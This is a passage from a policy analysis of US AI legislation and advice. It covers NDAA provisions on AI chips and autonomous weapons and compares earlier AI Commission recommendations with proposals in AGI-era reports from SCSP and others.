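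The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would have the Pentagon assess every year how much certain AI chips contribute to China's military power. These assessments would give Congress evidence about a policy it has mostly had to take on trust. The bill would also make the Pentagon's research security program permanent and create a military command for robotic and autonomous systems.

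Both chambers want new rules for autonomous weapons. The House would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, with procedures to identify the human commander responsible for each use of force. The Senate version is more detailed. The AI Commission had a chapter on autonomous weapons, but SCSP left the subject out of its AGI memo. Congress, however, had required the Pentagon to report on its autonomous weapons policy in each of the three previous NDAAs, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The policy was also a prominent issue in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026.

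Basumallik and colleagues describe no new AGI measure in either committee's bill. Congress may be waiting for the steering committee's report. Meanwhile, it is still revising the 2018 law. Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed rewriting section 238 of that law to put the chief digital and AI officer in charge of activities it once assigned to an unnamed senior official.

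### Which advice came back

The next table lists eight earlier recommendations that reappear in AGI-centered advice, some in a changed form, and gives their status in January 2025.

| Earlier recommendation | Status in January 2025 | Who repeated it |
|---|---|---|
| White House technology council | Not adopted | SCSP, as a small strategy team |
| Easier immigration for AI scientists | Not adopted | Hendrycks and colleagues |
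| Much more money for civilian AI research | Partly adopted | SCSP |
| Public computing for AI research | Partly adopted | SCSP, as an AGI cluster |
| Better testing of AI | Partly adopted | Hendrycks and colleagues, for private models |
| Experiments by military operators | Partly adopted | Mitre |
| Subsidies for chip factories | Adopted | Hendrycks and colleagues, as support for domestic factories |
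| Research security at universities | Adopted | SCSP, with private labs added |

Six of the eight repeated recommendations were unfinished, which fits the idea that advisers repeat proposals nobody has carried out. SCSP's impatience with "mere pilot programs" makes sense, since the Commission's plan for research computing had produced only a pilot.

The six are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the Commission's larger proposals were unfinished in January 2025. A random selection of old proposals would also have been mostly unfinished. A better test is whether the advisers left out proposals the government had already completed and kept those it had not.

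The AGI-era reports were fairly good at leaving out requests that had already been met. None of them asked for a direct line between the Pentagon's AI office and the deputy secretary, which existed at the time. SCSP, writing two months after Xi had made a commitment on nuclear weapons, did not repeat the earlier request for one. But SCSP also dropped the Digital Service Academy, the civilian reserve and immigration reform, none of which the government had adopted. Politics and cost probably explain those omissions.

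The two adopted items also fit the theory poorly, but for a different reason. By 2024 Congress had barred federally funded researchers from China's talent-recruitment programs, and the National Science Foundation had set up a center to advise universities on research security, much as the Commission had wanted. SCSP still asked for rigorous research security, though it added AGI labs, which the earlier measures had barely covered. Chip factories are a smaller problem for the theory. Congress had passed the subsidies, but Taiwan still made most of the world's advanced chips, so someone could reasonably think the job unfinished.

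A proposal can be both unfinished business and relabeled. SCSP had good reason to ask again for a technology council because the government had not created one, and it used AGI as a new way to ask. An open reminder differs from a relabeled request in that the adviser mentions the earlier one. The U.S.-China Commission did this in 2025 when it reminded Congress of its old recommendations on foreign investment. SCSP's memo cites the AI Commission's report for its list of threats but not for the council. A new President's staff could have read the memo without learning that many of the same people had asked for a stronger body four years earlier, or that Congress had declined to create it.
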